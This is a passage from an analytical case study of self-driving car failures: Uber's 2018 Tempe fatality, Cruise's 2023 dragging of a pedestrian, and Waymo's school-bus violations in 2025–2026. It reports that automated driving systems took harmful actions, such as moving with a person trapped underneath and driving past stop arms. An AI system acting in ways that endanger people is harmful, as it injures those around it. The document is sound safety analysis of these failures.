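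Changing just one of the two rules would have made very little difference. If Uber had allowed hard braking to soften a crash but kept the one-second wait, only 0.2 seconds would have remained for braking, and with the jerk limit the car would have slowed by less than 1 mph. If Uber had removed the wait but kept the rule against hard braking to soften a crash, the software would probably have classed the collision as unavoidable, since stopping from 43 mph at 7 m/s² takes about 26 metres, and slowed the car gently, as it did in reality. Changing both rules would have helped, but Uber would also have had to change the jerk limit to get most of the benefit.

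Others reached broadly similar figures. In UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop*, an engineer named Humphreys estimated from the preliminary findings that 1.3 seconds of braking could have cut the speed from 43 to 24 mph. The car could brake harder than its software allowed. Tempe police found that it could average 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it in just over 20 metres, almost exactly the distance that was left. That stopping distance is a best case because brakes take a moment to build up pressure.

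### Why Volvo's emergency braking was off

An ordinary XC90 has automatic emergency braking that can detect pedestrians and cyclists, and a warning that sounds before the car brakes. On Uber's test cars, both worked when a person was driving but switched off automatically when the ADS was engaged.

Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two reasons. The radars of the two systems used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize commands if Volvo's system and the ADS both sent braking commands, because Volvo had designed the module for a car with only one of those systems. IEE's engineers handled this kind of conflict over a shared actuator with integration rules.

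Volvo's factory system would brake hard even when it could only reduce the force of a collision, but Uber's ADS would not. The NTSB concluded that by switching off Volvo's system, Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing all its capabilities. No law prevented this, since federal safety standards did not require cars to have emergency braking.

After the crash, Volvo simulated what its warning and braking system would have done. It ran 20 versions of the crossing, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on at 1.4 seconds. With no reaction from the driver, the car avoided the collision in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In the 17 versions, braking delayed the car long enough for her to walk clear, though the car did not necessarily stop.

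The simulation assumed ideal sensors and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Ideal sensors are a generous assumption for a dark-clothed person beside a bicycle at night, whom Uber's software could not classify. Volvo also had an interest in the result. Its stated limits for the system suggest caution too. The system could respond to pedestrians and cyclists at up to 43 mph, about the speed the car was doing, but could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist, so it is hard to see how a car at 43 mph could have slowed to less than 10 mph before hitting anyone.

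Physical tests give some independent support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at speeds up to 37 mph. The factory system would likely have prevented Herzberg's death or at least made the impact much less severe, though the figure of 17 out of 20 is probably optimistic.

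The warning might also have helped, because it would have sounded 2.3 seconds before the ADS's own alarm, while the operator was looking down.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road and the ADS, rather than any of these design choices, as the probable cause. It said she failed to watch them because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. The last glance began about 6 seconds before the impact and lasted 5 seconds.

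Someone paying attention could probably have prevented the crash. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague standing with a bicycle near the median from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time.

The design nevertheless made the operator's job harder than it looks. The NTSB estimated that a driver had to be braking fully by about 2 seconds before impact to stop short of the pedestrian. The software detected the emergency at 1.2 seconds, gave no signal, and then waited a second for the operator to act. Even an attentive operator would have been too late if they relied on the software to spot the danger. To serve as a backup, the operator had to watch the road independently all the time, even though the car drove correctly on almost every trip.

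People monitor an automated system less carefully when it seldom fails, a problem researchers call automation complacency. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of complacency and found that Uber had not done enough to counter it. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator also took over logging unusual events on a tablet, and had nobody in the next seat to notice phone use.

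Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but seldom reviewed the video. Its managers had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in roughly the ten months before the crash and dismissed nine of them, but investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report* adds that the division had a technical system safety team, but no operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan. This may help explain why nobody examined the risk of having one distracted operator, a suppressed brake command and a disconnected Volvo system at the same time. Each decision behind that combination was meant to solve a practical problem, but nobody was responsible for assessing the decisions together.

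The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement. The interactions between the car's parts explain why the ADS failed to brake for her, but not why the car was on a public road with one unsupervised person as its main protection.

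Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court without admitting liability (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*).

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed every design choice described above:

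- Prediction keeps an object's earlier positions when its classification changes.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk can have the goal of crossing the road.
- The software no longer suppresses braking in an emergency. Uber shortened the one-second wait in stages, testing the effect, before removing it.
- The ADS brakes hard even if it can only soften a collision, and the jerk limit is 20 m/s³ instead of 5.
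- Volvo's warning and emergency braking stay on while the ADS drives.

In the rough calculation above, the new jerk limit alone would lower the impact speed from about 34 mph to about 23 mph if the car started braking at once.

To keep Volvo's system on, Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency, and the two companies agreed on the circumstances in which each system takes priority when both command the brakes. The technical obstacles that had justified disconnecting Volvo's system took at most nine months to solve.

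Uber also put a second person back in the car, installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and set up a separate safety department.

Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact, at a distance of about 88 metres, and predicted that she would cross. It would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, so the emergency rules would not have applied.

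This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Uber ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had studied for months, and the new software contained other changes too. We cannot tell from the result how much of the improvement came from better classification and how much from keeping the history. A more useful test would have kept the old, unstable labels and changed only the prediction rule.

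Uber also reported that removing action suppression had caused no increase in false alarms or unnecessary hard braking. But it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph, and the car in Tempe was traveling at almost 45 mph. A car needs less than a third of the distance to stop at 25 mph than at 45 mph, so the software has longer to confirm a detection before it has to brake hard. The false alarms that led Uber to suppress braking could return at higher speeds.

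## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, 2023

Five years after the Tempe crash, a driverless car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and braked to a stop without human input. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. Less than a tenth of a second after it stopped, its software started it moving again to pull over to a safer place. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

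Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car's data. Cruise blacked out much of Exponent's analysis before releasing it. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two accounts into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. His paper is much more critical of the car's design than either report.

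### From the crosswalk to the first stop

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light on the edge of Market Street, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars set off across the junction. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal, and crossed in front of them from right to left.

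The Cruise car was tracking the woman and correctly predicted that she would be out of its lane in time. She crossed the lane in 2.6 seconds, while the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph. Then oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan. By this point, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the planner checked only whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way, so the car kept going.

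The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, and she tumbled over its bonnet and roof. About a second later, the Cruise car's tracking of her began to drop out, and the software lost her history, as had also happened with the pedestrian in Tempe. She landed in the Cruise car's lane about 6.5 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it reached her.

The car began to brake and steer 0.25 seconds before impact. By then the perception system was no longer reporting a pedestrian, only that something occupied the space ahead. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel, and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

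Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had braked the moment she landed. Human drivers typically need at least 1.1 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect, so a person at the wheel would very probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that the industry promotes its cars as having superhuman reactions, and this car took half a second to respond. Exponent also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with its calculation, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the last moment when braking would have prevented the collision.

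### How the software chose to pull over

After a collision, a Cruise car either stayed where it had stopped or pulled over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a component called the Collision Detection Subsystem made the choice, based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. The parts of Exponent's analysis that Cruise left visible show roughly how this worked:

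1. Detect a collision. The subsystem combined several streams of data and registered a collision when they crossed a threshold. It got this right.
2. Decide what the car has hit. There were two categories, one for vehicles and other large objects and one for vulnerable road users, meaning people outside vehicles. Anything the software could not classify went into the second category. This answer was therefore right too, although perception had stopped recognising the woman as a person.
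3. Decide whether the impact was at the front, the rear or one of the sides. The subsystem worked this out from the object's tracked position just before contact. The woman was now so close that the lidars could see only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The subsystem concluded that she was beside the car.
4. Estimate the severity and choose a response. A frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop. The supposed side collision ranked as less severe, so the car began an "outermost lane stop", which meant finding a place to stop at the edge of the road.
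5. Check whether the car is already in a suitable place. It was, because it had stopped in the outermost lane. But the edge of that lane had the wrong label in the car's map, so the software rejected the spot and moved on.

Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor side impact. If another car clips a door, that car is beside the vehicle, and the road ahead may well be clear. Staying put can also be dangerous. NHTSA (2022), the US vehicle safety regulator, had opened an investigation into Cruise cars that stopped unexpectedly in traffic. It warned that other vehicles might hit the stopped cars, that passengers might get out into moving traffic, and that the cars might block emergency vehicles. Cruise said after the crash that its car had tried to pull over "to avoid causing further road safety issues", as CalMatters (2023) reported.

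Staying in place may have been less dangerous than it looked. *Cruise closes one robotaxi investigation with a recall* (2024) reports that when NHTSA closed that investigation, it had found no crash or injury in any of the cases of immobilised cars it reviewed. Koopman suggests that public anger over robotaxis blocking the streets may have pushed the designers towards moving the car quickly.

The same manoeuvre became dangerous here because the answer at step 3 was wrong. Every later step relied on the reported side impact without checking it against other evidence. Cruise's own summary described the map error as a contributing factor but "not a leading cause", which seems to understate it. With a correct map, the car would apparently have accepted its current position as a place to stop. Correcting either error would have kept the car still, so Wan and colleagues' replacement test would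 not single out one component.

### Seven seconds of movement

The car had evidence that a person was underneath it. A wide-angle camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them, and the car kept pulling over. The Autopian reported that Cruise's prepared answers for the media included the claim that the car had "detected the pedestrian at all times". Although the camera recorded her throughout, the software that decided whether to move had no usable information about where she was.

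A check designed to detect vehicle malfunctions ended the movement. About 3.8 seconds after the impact, the car's traction control reacted to a slipping wheel, because the woman's body was resisting the car's motion. The left rear wheel's rotation diverged from that of the other wheels, and at 5.8 seconds the mismatch put the car into a degraded state, a mode used when the software detects an apparent malfunction. According to Luu's detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the car had diagnosed a failed wheel-speed sensor. The sensor was working, and the mismatch arose because one wheel was spinning on the woman's leg.

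The car took another three seconds to stop. Without this mistaken diagnosis, it could have kept looking for a place to stop for up to 100 feet (30 metres) or a full block, so it was partly luck that the dragging ended where it did. A person might have been trapped without disturbing the wheels, and the check would then have found nothing wrong.

Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona, who could advise a car that needed help, connected within about five seconds of the impact, but the car had waited only about 0.05 seconds before moving again. Fortune (2024) reported that the car had already begun to pull over by the time a three-second video reached their screens. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one operator saw the woman land on the bonnet and heard the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either operator to confirm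 this.

It isn't clear whether the staff could have stopped the car in the few seconds that remained. The car was designed to move without their permission. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander called them two minutes after the crash.

### Whether the parts really worked

Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash. This finding alone does not show that the crash was an interaction failure. Exponent appears to have been looking for parts that broke or programs that malfunctioned, and a program can run exactly as its developers wrote it and still give a wrong answer.

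Exponent relied on data and documents from Cruise, did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the design, and did not review the company's wider approach to safety. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, criticised the heavy redactions and noted that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Even so, some of Exponent's findings are unfavourable to Cruise. For example, it stated that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

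At least one part was faulty by itself. The map contained an incorrect label, which is a data fault even if every program that reads the map works properly. Cruise's recall also described the Collision Detection Subsystem as defective.

Koopman prefers the term "functional insufficiency", from an international standard on vehicle safety. It covers a system that does what its designers intended but cannot cope with the situation it is in. The step that located the impact fits this description because it used the latest tracking data, as intended, but that data reflected the position of one of the pedestrian's legs.

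The wrong impact location and the wrong map label became harmful through interaction. If the tracker had covered the area right up to the bumper, the collision subsystem would have reported a frontal impact and the car would have stayed where it was. A correct map would have left the pullover routine with no place to move the car.

The rule that allowed the pullover is harder to excuse. As far as the published pages show, a car could hit something it had classed as a vulnerable road user and then drive off without establishing where that person was. Better tracking and mapping would not fully fix this. Even with both, a cyclist could fall against the side of the car and slide partly under it. The software would correctly report a side impact, and the car would pull over with the cyclist still partly underneath.

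The crash involved both an interaction failure and a missing requirement, and the missing requirement seems more important. If the car had been required to locate the person before moving, neither the wrong impact location nor the wrong map label would have been enough to set it in motion. A second requirement was missing earlier in the sequence. The planner did not have to consider what might happen if two other road users collided beside the car.

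### The limits of the minimal risk condition

Cruise designed the pullover to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that an ADS is meant to reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. Koopman points out that the usual engineering definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The risk does not have to be the lowest possible, although the term suggests that it is.

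The definition also describes where the car should end up, but gives designers little help in judging whether it is safe to get there. In San Francisco the car was already stationary. Moving to the kerb might have reduced the chance of a collision with another vehicle, but the most urgent danger was to the pedestrian it had hit.

When California officials asked why the car had moved, Cruise explained that the collision had triggered one minimal-risk manoeuvre, the pullover, and that a second had then brought the car to its final stop. Cruise therefore classed both the pullover, which dragged the woman, and the stop that ended the dragging as minimal-risk manoeuvres.

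Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it knows the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath. He also recommends a brief wait for remote staff. Waiting would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic after a harmless scrape, and it would help only if the staff could see enough to judge the situation. But avoiding an injury like this one justifies a delay of even half a minute, and here the staff were connected within seconds.

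### Whether the crash was too rare to foresee

Cruise called the crash an "extremely rare event" in a statement quoted by CBS News. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called it an "edge case". In internal discussions quoted by Koopman, staff argued that nobody could reasonably expect the Nissan to speed up, hit the woman and throw her into the next lane, and they called such a scenario an "insane hypothetical".

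The safety record partly supports this argument. Quinn Emanuel described the crash as the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) gives a slightly higher count. Of the 1,113 reports Cruise had identified that involved a conflict with a pedestrian, five ended in a collision, and three of those involved injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian.

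Koopman accepts that the sequence was unusual but thinks the car should have been more cautious from the start. It accelerated towards a pedestrian in its own lane because it predicted with high confidence that she would be gone. He considers this inconsistent with California law, which tells drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to take care and slow down. The law lets drivers take other action to protect the pedestrian instead, so it is debatable whether the car broke it. The practical argument for slowing down is stronger, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 13.5 mph the car would have needed only a little over half the braking distance it needed at 18.4 mph.

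The rarity argument is reasonable for the first impact, which most human drivers would not have avoided either, but it is much weaker for the dragging. Cruise's engineers could have asked what their car should do with somebody underneath it without predicting the Nissan's part in the crash. The recall report describes the problem more generally, as one that could follow a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". Someone who had tripped or collapsed in the road could be in that position with no other vehicle involved.

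### The recurrence estimate and the recall

On 3 October, the day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick software fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, citing the cars' overall safety record. The company then spent about three weeks searching its driving data and running simulations to find out how often the problem might recur. On 26 October it estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and paused driverless operations nationwide.

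For comparison, Koopman (2023) told Congress that human drivers in the US have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, Cruise's estimate covers just one fault, and a robotaxi can have many.

The estimate also implies that the fault would matter more as the company grew. If each of the 950 recalled systems were in a car that drove 50,000 miles a year, the cars would cover 47.5 million miles a year in total, enough for between one such collision every two years and almost five every year. Yet the company could easily miss the fault in early testing. The chance of seeing it at least once in five million miles is only about 40% at the higher rate and about 5% at the lower rate. Its early appearance suggests that the true rate may be near the higher end, though one crash is very little evidence.

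Cruise responded by updating the Collision Detection Subsystem. The company said that the new software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October, but the recall report doesn't explain what changed. The engineers might have improved how the subsystem located an impact, or they might have forbidden the car to move after hitting a person. Either change could pass a test that replayed this crash, but only the ban on moving would protect a person if the software again misjudged which side of the car they were on.

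By then Cruise had lost its permit to run driverless cars in California. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023) gave two main reasons: the cars were not safe for public operation, and the company had failed to disclose the pullover when it met officials the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably tried to show the officials a video of the whole event over a poor internet connection. It also found that nobody had told them about the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew about it. Vogt and other executives left, and Cruise cut about a quarter of its workforce. When NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had ceased business operations and none of its driving software was in use on public roads.

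## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025–2026

Uber and Cruise had each left out a requirement that their cars turned out to need. But Waymo's software had a rule for stopped school buses, and the company says the rule worked until an update changed a different part of the software.

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a folding stop sign that swings out from the side while children get on or off. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, school districts in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia, reported that Waymo's robotaxis were driving past such buses, sometimes after first stopping.

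### Two rules and a new predictor

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to report defects to the regulator, NHTSA. Waymo's software had long included features that keep the car from impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features are useful when, for example, a robotaxi is blocking a city bus from pulling out.

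A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how Waymo's robotaxis predicted what other road users intended to do. The new predictions sometimes led the software to treat a robotaxi waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, so the robotaxi drove on to get out of the way.

Waymo has not published the code, and much of its software is learned rather than written by hand, but its explanation amounts to two rules:

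| Rule | Applies at a signalling school bus before the August release? | Applies after it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay stopped while a school bus signals | Yes | Yes |
| Move if the car is impeding a priority vehicle | No | Sometimes |
| **What the car does** | Waits | Sometimes drives past the stop arm |

Neither rule's text changed. The update changed only how often the software judged the condition "impeding a priority vehicle" to be true.

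Waymo's repair stopped the software from ranking moving above staying stopped for a signalling bus, so moving evidently took precedence before the repair when both rules applied. That ranking was probably wrong from the start, but it did no visible harm while the two rules rarely applied together. A similar hidden mistake in the order of the rules caused the speed-limit failure in the Luxembourg experiments.

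The new predictions may even have been more accurate than the old ones. A stopped school bus will drive on once the children are clear, so a predictor that recognised this sooner could be more accurate and still trigger the move rule at the wrong moment. Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the bus will not move until its driver has closed the door and switched off the signals, so the car has no reason to move before then.

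The move rule had worked acceptably with the old predictor, and the new predictor would have been harmless with a planner that ranked the stay rule first, so this was an interaction failure. There should also have been a requirement that obeying a stop arm take priority over courtesy to a bus. Waymo changed the ranking instead of restoring the old predictor, which seems the better repair because it should still work if a later predictor makes the same prediction.

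### How each part could pass its own tests

Engineers commonly test a predictor by comparing its forecasts with what road users went on to do in recorded drives. If one recorded scene in 10,000 contains a signalling school bus, a new predictor could get all of those scenes wrong, correct the forecast in 1% of the others, and still score almost one percentage point higher overall than the old one. A forecast that the bus will soon set off might not even count as an error. The score also doesn't measure what the planner will do with the forecasts.

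A test of the move rule would also pass. Under this rule, the car should move if it is impeding a priority vehicle and should not move otherwise. A test of the rule alone specifies whether the car is impeding one. The rule had not changed, so it would give the same results as before. The stay rule would pass a similar test, with a signalling bus and a car that is in nobody's way.

Even a regression test, which engineers rerun after a software change to check that old behaviour still holds, could miss the fault. If it fed the planner predictions stored from an earlier drive, they would come from the old predictor. To catch the fault, the test had to run the new predictor together with both rules, in a scene where the new predictor made the car seem to be in the way.

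Such scenes may have been uncommon. Waymo told CBS News that its cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*), and reported violations are far fewer. If the fault appeared in one encounter in 500, 20 simulated bus stops would have only about a 4% chance of revealing it. Waymo has not said which whole-system tests the August release passed. Engineers could also have found the problem without relying on a test to trigger it, by listing every rule that used predicted intentions and working out what each would do if those predictions changed.

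### From the first known event to the recall

Waymo installed the August release on most of its cars in mid-September. On 22 September, one of these cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo found this case by monitoring its fleet and later identified it as the first known event caused by the fault.

In October, Waymo's engineers analysed a rise in the rate at which its cars were passing signalling buses, and traced some of the events to the conflict between the rules. Media reports about a car in Atlanta prompted NHTSA to open its own investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). On 30 October, a safety committee at Waymo decided to release the repair as a hotfix, outside the normal schedule. The cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November, the last of them eight weeks after the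 first known event.

The Austin school district did not think the repair had worked. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from its lawyers dated 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five occurred after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

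The staged rollout could explain some of those five violations, because a car might have run the old software until 17 November. Waymo had reassured the district by letter on the day the rollout began.

Four days after the district's letter, NHTSA's head of defect investigations, Topka, asked Waymo whether it had paused operations, had a suitable fix and planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue a recall. The company announced the recall three days later but said it would not suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

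The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owned all of them and had already updated them, so the recall required no further work. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

### Violations that the recall does not explain

The conflict between the two rules cannot account for every violation, because some happened before the new predictor came into general use in mid-September. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars* reports that Austin's videos went back to the first week of classes in August.

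The totals do not match either. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault, while the district counted 19 violations. Even if all 12 citations came from Austin, seven violations would remain unexplained, unless Waymo knew of related cases that had not led to a citation.

Koopman also argues that the explanation does not fit the videos. The recall report describes cars that slowed or stopped for a bus and then set off again, but he says that many of the recorded cars never visibly slowed. The Atlanta incident that prompted NHTSA's investigation might fit Waymo's account better, because that car was in the bus's way, unlike one that drives past in another lane without slowing. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street to the right of the bus, passed in front of it near children who were getting off, turned left around it and drove past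 the stop arm on the other side.

Waymo's statements do not rule out other causes. The company said only that the software issue "contributed" to the incidents, and the November update included other improvements to behaviour around school buses.

One likely cause is that the software has trouble recognising the bus's signals. Lung and Carlson (2026) reported in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo met the Austin district in December to review data on "various light patterns and conditions". If the software doesn't detect the flashing lights, the stay rule never applies, however highly Waymo has ranked it.

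### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin came upon a school bus that was picking up students on the opposite side of an undivided road. The bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) bases this sequence of events on video evidence.

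The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three human-driven vehicles then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent a prompt to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another human-driven vehicle passed, the agent answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

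The November repair could not have prevented this. It gave staying stopped priority over moving when a bus was signalling. The software followed its rules, but the agent had just told it, incorrectly, that this bus was not signalling.

Self-driving companies say their vehicles do not automatically follow such advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, assured Senator Edward Markey that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only if they can do so safely. In its letter to Markey of 17 February, Waymo also said that the ADS can reject an agent's advice. Markey's office concluded in its subsequent report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, that the January incident casts doubt on this assurance.

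The assurance is stronger for some kinds of advice than for others. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggests a path around an obstacle, and the car delays taking it because a cyclist is about to enter that path. The ADS can check a suggested path against its own sensor data, but an answer about a bus's signals is much harder to check if the ADS requested help because its own reading was uncertain. Waymo says its cars sometimes request help even when they could proceed confidently, so the ADS may have had stronger evidence than the prompt suggests. If so, the answer should not have overridden that evidence.

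Adding a person to the system also adds interfaces. Engineers have to decide when the software should send the agent a question, how to word it, which images to show, and how much weight to give the answer. The January prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could have answered either. A strobing light can also look unlit in a single image. The NTSB has not said what the agent saw or why they answered as they did.

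Other drivers may also have contributed. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson) reported that the passing vehicles prompted the car to request help, whereas the NTSB's account gives only the order of events. If that report is right, the software correctly stopped for the bus, then became less certain of that decision because other drivers passed illegally.

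Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. Neither seems a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, not in the Philippines, where about half of Waymo's agents work. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres. The car had already stopped for the signals when it sent its query, so images a fraction of a second old should still have shown them.

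Human help can make the system less safe even if the agents are usually right. A car that stays stopped when unsure is safe for the children, but a wrong "No" from an agent can set it moving. As a hypothetical example, if the fleet met 5,000 signalling school buses a week, asked for help at 2% of them, and got a wrong "No" to 1% of those requests, one car a week would drive past a stop arm on a human's advice. Waymo's agents do not watch the cars continuously, and a typical exchange lasts seconds. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, which matters most when many cars ask for help at once.

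If an agent wrongly says "Yes", the car waits longer than it needs to, but if the agent wrongly says "No", the car may drive towards a child. Waymo could therefore let a single agent's answer keep a car stopped but require stronger evidence, such as agreement between two agents, before letting it pass. On 3 December, almost six weeks before the January incident, NHTSA asked Waymo what criteria allowed the ADS or remote assistance to decide that a car could proceed past a stopped school bus.

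### What happened after the repair

The NTSB also knows of an incident on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* put the Austin total at 24 violations by the middle of that month, and a later opinion piece in the same publication put it at 25. In early December, the district had offered Waymo a car park for tests with its buses. Waymo updated its software again a couple of weeks later, but the violations continued.

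The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January and has not yet determined a probable cause. CBS News reported then that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, which would mean a final report in early 2027. The agency can recommend changes but cannot enforce them.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA, which can require a recall, opened a recall query to investigate whether the earlier repair was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA said it opened the query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said that every affected car had the repair.

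This shows that the repair left a substantial problem unsolved, but not that the violations became more frequent. The period after the repair was much longer than the roughly two months between the August release's wide deployment and the repair, and NHTSA had asked Waymo to report every incident it knew of, including any in which a car passed a bus that was only starting to extend its stop arm. Austin's count rose by only about six after the November letter, so many of the later incidents in NHTSA's total probably came from other places or from Waymo's own records.

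The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging. The period includes roughly 20 weeks of school, in which Austin alone would have recorded about 30 violations at the rate of autumn 2025. But citations are an incomplete measure, because a camera or a police officer has to catch the car. Waymo has not said which change led to the drop in citations, so outsiders can't tell whether it improved the recognition of signals, the handling of agents' answers or something else.

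### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

In December 2025, Waymo said that the November updates had made its cars perform better than human drivers around school buses. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, repeated the claim in January, calling their performance "superior to human drivers".

Nobody could check the comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers, because Waymo's public statements did not include violation rates for both. Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. School Bus Fleet cites a 2025 survey that put the number of illegal passings at about 39.3 million, and on 12 January five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car.

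Critics made their own estimates of how Waymo compares with human drivers. Koopman divided Waymo's 24 violations in Austin by a local fleet of about 200 cars, which gives 12%, compared with roughly 1% for human-driven cars. The opinion piece in School Transportation News compared one in four Waymo cars with one in 263 ordinary vehicles, a ratio of about 65 to 1. The estimates differ so much partly because they are based on different fleet sizes.

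Both comparisons are unfair to Waymo in one respect, because a robotaxi drives far more than a private car. In its letter to Markey, Waymo reported more than 4 million miles a week from more than 3,000 cars. That is about 70,000 miles per car per year, five or six times as much as a typical American car. Adjusting for mileage reduces Koopman's ratio to about 2 to 1 and the other to about 11 to 1, so Waymo still does worse. But mileage is a poor measure of how often a car encounters a school bus. Many robotaxi trips take place in the evening, when few school buses are running, while commuters drive when the buses are out.

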